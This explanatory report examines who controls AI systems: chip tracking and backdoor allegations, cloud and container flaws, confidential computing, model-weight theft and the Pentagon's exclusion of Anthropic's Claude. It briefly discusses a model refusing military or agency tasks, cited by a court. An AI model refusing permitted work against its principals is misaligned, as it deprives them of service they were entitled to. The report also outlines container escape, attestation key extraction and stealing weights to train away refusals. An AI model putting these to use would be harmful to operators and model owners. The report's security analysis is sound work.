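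The settlement of 30 June left that threat in place. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to a hearing or appeal.

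The government has also begun to influence who gets a new model first. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 in June, it initially limited access, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step. Lutnick can also change the list of approved Mythos users at any time.

Releasing a model in stages is sensible if the first users are defenders. A browser company that gets a powerful model a month before the public can fix flaws that criminals would otherwise use it to find. But whose systems get fixed early depends on who is on the approval list. Software companies on the list can pass fixes on to customers everywhere through updates, but a Portuguese water company with its own control software gets no such help unless it is on the list too.

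### A request to stop looking

In December 2026, the government reportedly tried to influence what developers study as well as what they sell. While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had told the government. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA did not immediately respond to questions about this, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

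OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on 5 December that neither mentioned such a request nor announced a pause. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The news agency AFP took this as a sign that their tests were continuing. The companies did accept other limits by restricting access to the findings, keeping their methods secret and consulting the government closely about what to disclose and when. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards may hinder academic cryptographers too.

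A pause would reduce the chance that a dangerous method leaks from an American laboratory, but it would not protect information that spies have already copied. The NSA warned on 2 December that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later, as WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reported. If a ministry sends a secret message with vulnerable encryption today, an adversary can record it and wait years for a way to read it. Replacing the encryption sooner would protect the ministry's later messages, and early discoveries give organisations a reason to hurry. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to take several years to replace their own encryption, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

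Secrecy creates a further problem for users abroad. The NSA protects American communications, but it also breaks foreign codes, so it could benefit from weaknesses that other countries do not know about. It has publicly urged everyone to replace the older encryption, which suggests that it is not trying to preserve those weaknesses. But a foreign bank must decide which systems to replace first without knowing what the NSA and two American companies know about the weaknesses.

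## Can the chips or the cloud operator be turned against the user?

Customers notice at once when a government cuts off their AI model, but spying can continue for years while the service seems normal. States have tampered with hardware, although the best-documented cases involve encryption machines and network equipment rather than AI processors. It is usually easier to read what a ministry types into its AI assistant through the cloud's software, its administrators or a legal order than by tampering with the chips.

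### Where someone could get in

| Point of entry | Access needed | What it could yield | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The designer's engineers or its blueprints | A hidden weakness in every unit sold | A known case with encryption machines |
| Manufacture | A chip or circuit-board factory | Altered chips or boards | A laboratory demonstration and a disputed report |
| Shipping | The package, for a few hours | Control of one customer's equipment | A known case with network equipment |
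| Firmware | The update system, or a flaw in the firmware | Control that survives reinstalling other software | Known attacks on servers |
| Shared cloud software | An account on the same machine, or a supplier's update system | Many customers' data and models | Serious flaws and known attacks through updates |
| Administrators | A job at the operator, or stolen credentials | Data, keys and the power to switch systems off | Known cases |
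| Legal orders | Jurisdiction over the operator | Copies of customers' data | Known and routine |

The clearest case at the design stage is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020 that American and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. Crypto AG sold more than 100 governments machines whose codes the two countries' intelligence services could break.

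Evidence of tampering during manufacture is weaker. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan built a working processor with a tiny hidden circuit that ordinary tests would be very unlikely to find. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese spies had added chips to Supermicro's server boards, but Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. Malware that got into TSMC through a supplier in 2018 disrupted production, but that is much easier than secretly altering a chip.

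Leaked documents published in 2014 described how the NSA intercepted packages of network equipment, added implants and sent the equipment on to the buyers. Attackers can also get in after delivery through firmware, the basic software built into a device. In June 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, firmware that several server makers use in the small controllers that let administrators restart and reinstall servers remotely.

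Tampering at the design stage affects the most machines, but a single discovery could ruin the designer's business everywhere. An altered chip must also send out the data it collects, which is hard from an isolated network. The American government can already order an American cloud company to hand over a customer's files, so it would gain little by altering the chips in that company's servers. It has a stronger reason to tamper with hardware if the target runs its own servers.

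Many organisations would struggle to tell where they are exposed. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations, and 14 people (78%) said their organisation had only limited or partial knowledge of its AI supply chain. The sample was small and the respondents were about to attend a workshop on the subject, so the survey is weak evidence about organisations in general.

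### China's inquiry into the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, which the United States had allowed it to sell in China again that month. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator feared someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely.

In its statement, quoted in Security Affairs' *China Presses Nvidia Over Alleged Backdoors in H20 Chips Amid Tech Tensions*, the regulator gave two grounds. American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and, it claimed, unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was "mature". The regulator did not identify a suspicious circuit, piece of code or incident. No technical finding from the inquiry appears to have become public.

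Nvidia denied the allegation within days in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post with a Chinese version for WeChat. The denial is not proof either, and Nvidia would struggle to offer any, because the H20 has tens of billions of transistors and no outside inspector could check them all.

The experts' supposed claim has some basis. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) pointed out that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already had many of the functions needed to verify or restrict their use, and that some companies could remotely deactivate certain features. But the allegation remains unsupported, because the ability to build a remote switch does not show that the H20 has one. Beijing also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases, since it wanted Chinese laboratories to use Huawei's chips.

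### Checking a chip's location

The tracking that worried China works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, or "ping", and times the reply. Through optical fibre, the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. A cautious inspector would allow 150 kilometres, in case part of the route used radio, which is faster than fibre.

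Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds from a chip that should be in Johor. Even if the signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. The nearest Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip can't be in China. An inspector can't tell from the reply time exactly where the chip is or what it is computing.

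A slow reply is much weaker evidence than a fast one, because the delay could come from congestion, an indirect cable or a chip that takes several milliseconds to prepare an answer. The method also works poorly near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive in under a millisecond to rule out that the chip is in China.

The chip must also prove its identity, or a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Johor to reply in its place. It does this by signing each reply with a secret key stored inside it, but anyone who extracted that key could use another machine to forge the replies. CNAS warned that commercial security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

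Nvidia has started using a version of this method to catch smugglers. On 30 November 2026, it announced that neoclouds (specialist AI cloud companies) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates a chip's location from signal delay and data about the server, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

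Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors, only about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalty for customers who refuse. A smuggler can also choose not to run the software, and Nvidia then learns only that the chip has stopped reporting. Nvidia will therefore keep visiting customers' sites to check that chips "remain where they are permitted to be", in the company's words, quoted in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

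### What Congress may require

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Act in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Congress had not yet voted on the final bill.

The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require pings. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would let the Commerce Department choose software, firmware, hardware or physical checks, including "periodic" inspections. The department would have up to a year after the Act became law to impose them. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that inspections should be random, because an operator who knows the date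 can prepare. CNAS describes a case that supports this objection, in which a smuggler installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China.

The same package includes two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking tools and require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines already in China. This would give the United States some influence over Chinese factories even after a sale.

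The chip industry questioned whether tracking was possible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not answer questions about his account. Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible, at least for cooperative customers.

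### Would such features make chips less secure?

Nvidia also objects that secret back doors and kill switches would help hackers and hostile states and reduce trust in American technology, as the journalist Jiahui Huang reports in *Nvidia Reiterates Its Chips Don’t Have Back Doors*. The company's critics and supporters both cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the NSA promoted in the 1990s. CNAS treats the chip as an example of bad design and argues that a good mechanism needs neither secret access nor surveillance.

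Whether a chip feature can be turned against the user depends on what it can do. For a location check, the chip only has to answer a ping, and it may already have the signing key it needs. The risk is in the surrounding software, because programs that collect data from thousands of servers are attractive to hackers, and a later update could make them collect more. Nvidia has made one such program, Fleet Intelligence, open source, so customers can at least examine the code.

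CNAS also describes "offline licensing", which is much more dangerous for the user. The chip would use up a licence as it worked and slow down or stop when the licence ran out. If installed chips needed a new licence every month, an embargo could stop them within a month instead of only delaying new deliveries. Anyone who stole the key for signing licences could keep smuggled chips running, and an attacker who blocked renewals could shut down a hospital's servers.

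The Chip Security Act requires a way to detect diversion but not a remote kill switch, so Nvidia's objection to kill switches is a poor argument against the Act itself. But a foreign buyer would have reason to worry if Congress later added a licensing requirement to the same system.

### One flaw in many clouds

Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one server. Each program runs in a container, a software package that is supposed to keep it separate from the others. The Nvidia Container Toolkit connects containers to Nvidia's processors. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed in *NVIDIAScape* that a flaw in the toolkit could let a malicious container break out and take full control of the server.

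An attacker who got that far could steal or change the data and models of every other customer on the same hardware. The Hacker News (2025) reported Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. An ordinary account on a shared server could be enough to exploit it, without help from a cloud employee.

The 37% is not the share of the world's AI servers that an attacker could have broken into, because some companies had a whole server to themselves, with no other customers on it to fear, and some clouds put a stronger barrier around each customer. Wiz, which Google owns, also sells protection against such flaws. Nvidia had a fix ready when Wiz published its findings. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the official record of the flaw, listed no known exploitation a day after disclosure, which is too early to show that nobody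 ever used it.

Buying from a second cloud company gives little protection if both use the same toolkit. This flaw was the toolkit's third serious one in less than a year. Wiz advises cloud companies to add a stronger barrier than containers, such as virtualisation, which gives each customer a separate simulated computer. Operators can replace faulty software in days, but a flaw in the silicon might remain until the owner replaces the chip.

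### Administrators and legal orders

The people who maintain a cloud system may be able to read the data on it. In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers passed commands to "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, who typed them in. Many escorts lacked the technical skill to recognise a harmful command. The systems held sensitive but unclassified military data.

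Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an outside audit of the escort programme and a separate investigation into what the engineers had done. President Trump signed a law banning such access in December 2025. The arrangement was dangerous, but ProPublica did not report that anyone had used it to steal data.

An outsider can also steal an administrator's powers. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary.

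A government with jurisdiction over the operator can legally require it to hand over users' data. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, a cloud company that receives a valid order must hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in another country. In June 2025, a legal director at Microsoft France told a French Senate committee under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never get French data without France's consent, though he said this had never happened. A 2008 surveillance law also let the American government collect foreigners' communications from American providers for intelligence purposes without a separate warrant for each person. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA was using this law to get data from Microsoft, Google and others. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence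 work.

Private lawsuits can also affect what an operator keeps. In May 2025, a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete, as evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. OpenAI had to keep saving new conversations until September.

A ministry can encrypt its stored files and keep the keys itself, so a cloud company ordered to hand over the files could provide only unreadable data. This doesn't work for an ordinary AI request, because the model has to process unencrypted text to answer it.

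### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing tries to close that gap by letting a processor work on data that the cloud's administrators cannot read. It depends on attestation, a cryptographic proof of which hardware and software a machine is running. Suppose a bank wants to run a model on a rented server:

1. During manufacture, the chip receives a unique secret key, and its maker signs a certificate for the matching public key.
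2. When the server starts, the hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of the firmware and software it loads.
3. The bank sends a random number. The chip signs it together with the fingerprints, so the operator can't reuse an old answer.
4. The bank checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of software it has approved.
5. If everything matches, the bank and the protected part of the machine agree on an encryption key, and the bank sends its data.
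6. The hardware decrypts the data only inside the protected area, blocks the operator's software from reading it there, and encrypts the answer before it leaves.

Attestation identifies the software a server is running but does not show that the software is safe. If the approved program copies every request to a log, the attestation will still be valid. The bank must also trust the chipmaker, whose certificates support the whole process. Attestation also does not prevent the operator from switching the server off.

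Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on protection in the server's main processor, the CPU, to isolate memory and verify code, so a weakness in the CPU could expose data on the AI processor. They cite a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, that removes this dependence. No current product stops an attacker from combining several permitted operations to get data out.

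Commercial confidential computing products do not promise to withstand physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from servers with current Intel and AMD processors. They showed that this also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's AI processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, which would stop most criminals but not the company or government that controls the building. Confidential computing therefore protects users well against a snooping remote administrator, but less well against a hostile operator with physical access to the servers.

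### What SL5 would require from chip buyers

Security Level 5 (SL5), a term from a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights, is meant to stop attacks by the most capable states. In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues released the first draft of a voluntary SL5 standard for AI laboratories. They assume an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, and they hope to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029.

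One proposal is for buyers to write security features into their contracts for AI processors. The processor should have its own identity and attestation key, control access to its own memory, run only authorised code, encrypt data it sends to other processors and resist physical tampering. Buyers must negotiate these features during the chip's design, because nobody can add them to a finished chip. Only a few customers are big enough to influence Nvidia's designs, so a Portuguese hospital, for example, would depend on what larger buyers had asked for.

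The buyer should test a sample of the processors before accepting a delivery, to check that the server cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend physical inspection with X-rays, electrical tests and materials analysis. Suppliers should pass the same requirements on to their subcontractors.

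Sampling works better against widespread tampering than against a targeted attack. If someone had altered 1% of the chips in a large delivery, a random sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one altered chip. If they had altered only one chip in 1,000, the chance would be under 10%. Tests would also have to detect the alteration, and they might miss a hidden circuit that stayed inactive until it received a signal. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a back door added during manufacture could bypass every other protection.

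For the most sensitive servers, they also require shielded racks that reduce electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. These emissions can reveal what a machine is processing.

### Stealing a model from a server abroad

A developer that serves a closed model from servers in another country usually has to copy the model's weights to those servers. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can try to train away its refusals. The developer cannot take the stolen copy back, as Meta found in 2023 when the weights of its LLaMA model leaked onto public websites.

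A foreign government could recruit a technician, hack the operator or send police to seize the servers. Encryption protects model weights on a disk if the keys are stored elsewhere. But the weights must be readable inside the processor while the model runs, so the host could try to attack them there. Keeping servers in the home country does not remove the threat from insiders. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. He took files about Google's chips and the software that runs them, not model weights.

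Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. At one megabit a second, copying DeepSeek R1's weights would take 62 days instead of nine minutes. If a token takes up about four bytes, the slower connection could carry some 31,000 tokens a second, enough to send 50 a second to each of about 600 people. Raising the limit tenfold would serve 6,000 people but let a thief copy the weights in about six days. The method therefore suits a laboratory's internal research better than a popular chatbot. A public service couldn't fully meet SL5 anyway, because the standard allows no connection to outside networks.

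A developer can avoid much of the risk by keeping its best model in its home country and answering foreign requests from there. A round trip between Dubai and Virginia takes at least 110 milliseconds through fibre, which hardly matters if the model takes several seconds to write its answer. But a bank in Dubai may be barred from sending its customers' data to Virginia, in which case it can only use a model that the developer is willing to risk putting on a server in the Gulf.

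## What changes when armed forces rely on commercial AI?

Armed forces can avoid a hostile host by running commercial models on networks they control, but they still depend on the companies that train, host and connect those models. On 27 February 2026, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) gave itself six months to stop using Anthropic's Claude. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. American forces were using Claude in their main intelligence platform and took more than seven months to remove it.

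### From the developer to the analyst

A military analyst rarely deals with the developer of a model. Anthropic trains Claude, a cloud provider supplies the servers, and an integrator, a company that combines several suppliers' software into one product, connects the model to military data. Palantir is the integrator for the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon uses to organise satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. Each participant has a different kind of control:

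| Participant | What it can change | How it can stop the service |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and the updates it offers | Withhold new versions or end the contract |
| Cloud provider | The servers and the software that runs on them | Disable the customer's account |
| Integrator | Which model handles a task and what data it receives | Disconnect the model or withdraw the whole platform |
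| Armed force | Which versions it accepts | Order its staff and contractors to stop |

Sharing a commercial cloud can also endanger its other customers, since Iran said it had attacked Amazon's Bahrain site for hosting American military work.

Anthropic had little control over Claude after delivery. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partners' platforms since March 2025. Anthropic limited its use only by contract and could not enforce the limits technically or see directly what the military did with the model. Claude Gov had a tool that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything.

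An Anthropic executive said in court papers quoted by AI News (2026) that staff could not log in to a military system to change or disable a model during an operation. Updates needed the government's approval. In a later filing, the company added that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

OpenAI chose a different arrangement for its classified work. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it will provide its models only through the cloud, run and update its own safety filters, and involve engineers with security clearances. OpenAI can therefore intervene in a running service in ways that Anthropic could not.

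### Claude and Maven in the war with Iran

On 17 March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, had discussed replacing the Anthropic products that American forces were using in operations in Iran. How the forces used them is less certain. Former officials and contractors, many of them unnamed, told the BBC that analysts organised images in Maven, then fed data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

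On 28 February, the first day of the war, at least one American missile struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed scores of children. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* put the death toll at 175. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Human Rights Watch (2026) verified 14 videos and photographs taken just after the strike or during the rescue, but these cannot show how the military chose its target.

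Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation for the school strike. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated target information, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The site had once been part of the naval compound. If the military's records still listed it as part of the compound, either a person or a model reading them could have mistaken the school for a military site. Newswav reports that planners had added hundreds of locations to possible target lists in the weeks before the strike, which would have left less time to check each one. It was unclear whether the school was on one of those lists.

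No published evidence shows that Claude selected the school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the military did not necessarily use Maven's Claude tools for this attack. Amnesty International USA reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "a human made that final call, not Claude". Even if he is right, a model could still have suggested the target.

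The Pentagon's investigation could settle the question, but four months after the strike the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither formally released the findings nor directly accepted blame. A Senate committee voted to restrict Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he released them. Newsweek reported in late November that the findings were still unpublished, and that press reports citing officials had also blamed over-reliance on AI. That charge does not implicate Claude in particular, because an analyst can rely too heavily on a target list that no language model compiled.

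### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

Anthropic's military contracts always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The Pentagon raised no security objection at first. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work and in July 2025 gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for general work. The Pentagon demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Hegseth required a similar clause in every AI services contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

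Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that current models were too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets without a person, and that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. The American government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, replied that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred the uses Anthropic feared. He added that the public has to place some trust in the military to behave properly, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

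This disagreement had practical consequences for purchased data, because the law permits its use and a promise to obey the law does not rule it out. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Michael's last offer would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of such data. OpenAI reached its own deal that day and accepted "all lawful purposes", but on 2 March it announced an extra clause that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. If the source was right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI within days much of what it had refused Anthropic. OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons is weaker, because it requires human control only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already does.

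Hegseth had given Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company. The formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) interpreted it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

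### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that the company did not fit the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which came after two of the three measures.

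The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers manipulation by "any person". The majority concluded that the person need not be hostile, and found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public criticism, had prompted the designation. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA did require malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

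Both rulings stand, so the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and contracts, but other agencies may use it, and contractors may use it for other work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive.

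### Was Anthropic a security risk?

The government first argued that Anthropic could turn Claude off or send a harmful update during an operation. It later dropped the claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. It also conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining objection was distrust of Anthropic, which Michael's department attributed to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

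The D.C. Circuit accepted a different argument, that Anthropic can influence what the model will refuse to do because it trains each version and could in theory offer updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court cited earlier refusals even though Anthropic had resolved them. In the best-documented refusal, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov. The government had also presented evidence that Anthropic once objected that a potential operation would break its terms.

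An unexpected refusal during an attack could get people killed, so the Pentagon has good reason to worry about how a supplier trains its model. But the Pentagon can test each version and keep using one that passes. Testing may miss a rare refusal, as it may with OpenAI's and Google's models. If the power to influence a model makes a company dangerous, the Pentagon should worry more about OpenAI, which keeps "full discretion" over safety filters that it can update while the service is running.

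Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". That is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Judge Lin agreed it could do, but a weaker reason to ban contractors from using Claude, especially since the Pentagon itself kept using it during a war. Anthropic had also offered to supply Claude at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, until a replacement was ready.

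The designation may make other suppliers keep doubts about their products' reliability to themselves, for fear of being blacklisted. Anthropic told its customer that Claude was too unreliable for a particular use, which an army needs to know. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the ruling could apply much more widely, perhaps to a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills.

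### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

Anthropic lost a military customer that wanted fewer restrictions, whereas Microsoft cut off part of its service to Israel's Defense Ministry. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report* identifies the unit as Unit 8200, a surveillance agency that collected millions of everyday calls in Gaza and the West Bank and analysed the audio with AI.

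Microsoft (2025) said its standard terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians, and it hired a law firm to investigate reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after finding preliminary evidence for the reports. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) adds that the disabled services included cloud and AI services, but that Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

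Microsoft could enforce its terms because it ran the servers. But it opened the review only after journalists published their findings, and then took seven weeks to act, so a cloud provider may not notice a use that it has the power to stop. Publication also gave the unit seven weeks' warning that it might lose the service. The Israeli government could not order Microsoft to continue, whereas Hegseth could at least threaten Anthropic with the Defense Production Act.

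### Would a second supplier solve the problem?

Michael has called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on one model. In Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, he describes having several models as the "number one idea". The Pentagon's experience shows how long a change can take when the second supplier is not ready:

| 2026 | Progress in replacing Claude |
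|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth sets a six-month deadline |
| 17 March | Stanley says it will take more than a month to begin the change |
| June | The Pentagon is testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| Late August | The deadline passes |
| 10 September | Michael says 90% of the work has moved, and that Maven moved "months ago" |
| About the end of September | The BBC's sources say forces are still using Claude, including in operations against Iran |
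| 5 October | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

The Pentagon's move away from Claude took 220 days. An armed force that needed that long would have no replacement for the last 39 days if its supplier gave six months' notice, or for all 220 if the supplier stopped without notice. However, the Pentagon might have moved faster if it had lost Claude at once, since some staff were reluctant to give it up. Michael's account of Maven conflicts with the BBC's, so it is unclear how long the most important part of the move took.

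Several things have to be ready before a second supplier can take over, starting with security clearance. Anthropic's took 18 months, so a supplier starting from nothing would need more than twice as long to get clearance as the Pentagon took to replace Claude. xAI won approval for classified work in the same week as the ban, so the Pentagon must have been considering it already.

The new model also has to work with the data, permissions and software around it. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed these systems are "not just plug and play". Small companies faced the same problem. Within days of the ban, ten defence companies backed by one investor had stopped using Claude for defence work, which required only an instruction to staff, but they were still looking for a replacement, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech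 companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

Testing also has to start again, because two models that are equally accurate on average may fail on different images or instructions. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing possible replacements in June, more than three months after the order. After testing, analysts must learn which of the new model's answers to doubt.

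There is little evidence on how staff adapted. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, but he had an interest in making the change look successful. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed features GenAI.mil lacked, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

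A second supplier that is already cleared, connected and in regular use would avoid most of this delay. It would protect an army if one developer went bankrupt, fell behind or refused a contract, but would help less if both objected to the same use. On the day of the ban, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's limits on military use. Analysts also use ChatGPT and Grok through Palantir's Maven system, so a failure at Palantir could cut them off from every model at once.

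## What can states without their own frontier AI do?

When the Pentagon dropped Claude, it could turn to other American models. Most governments have no developer of comparable models subject to their own laws, so their second supplier is often another company that Washington can give orders to. They can still control part of their AI. A small state can run capable models on its own servers with its own staff for tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, though it cannot afford to make the chips or keep up with the best American and Chinese models.

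Governments call such efforts "sovereign AI", but they mean very different things by the term. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts projects that a government ties to its strategic interests and backs with substantial public investment in domestic compute, models or data, and had found 184 by June 2026.

### Six kinds of control

*Sovereign AI* (2025), an academic paper, names data, compute and models among the things a state may want to control. It helps to split compute in two, because running a model costs far less than making chips. A state also needs legal powers and skilled people. The costs below come mostly from Woodward and Rogoyski, who offer them as rough orders of magnitude:

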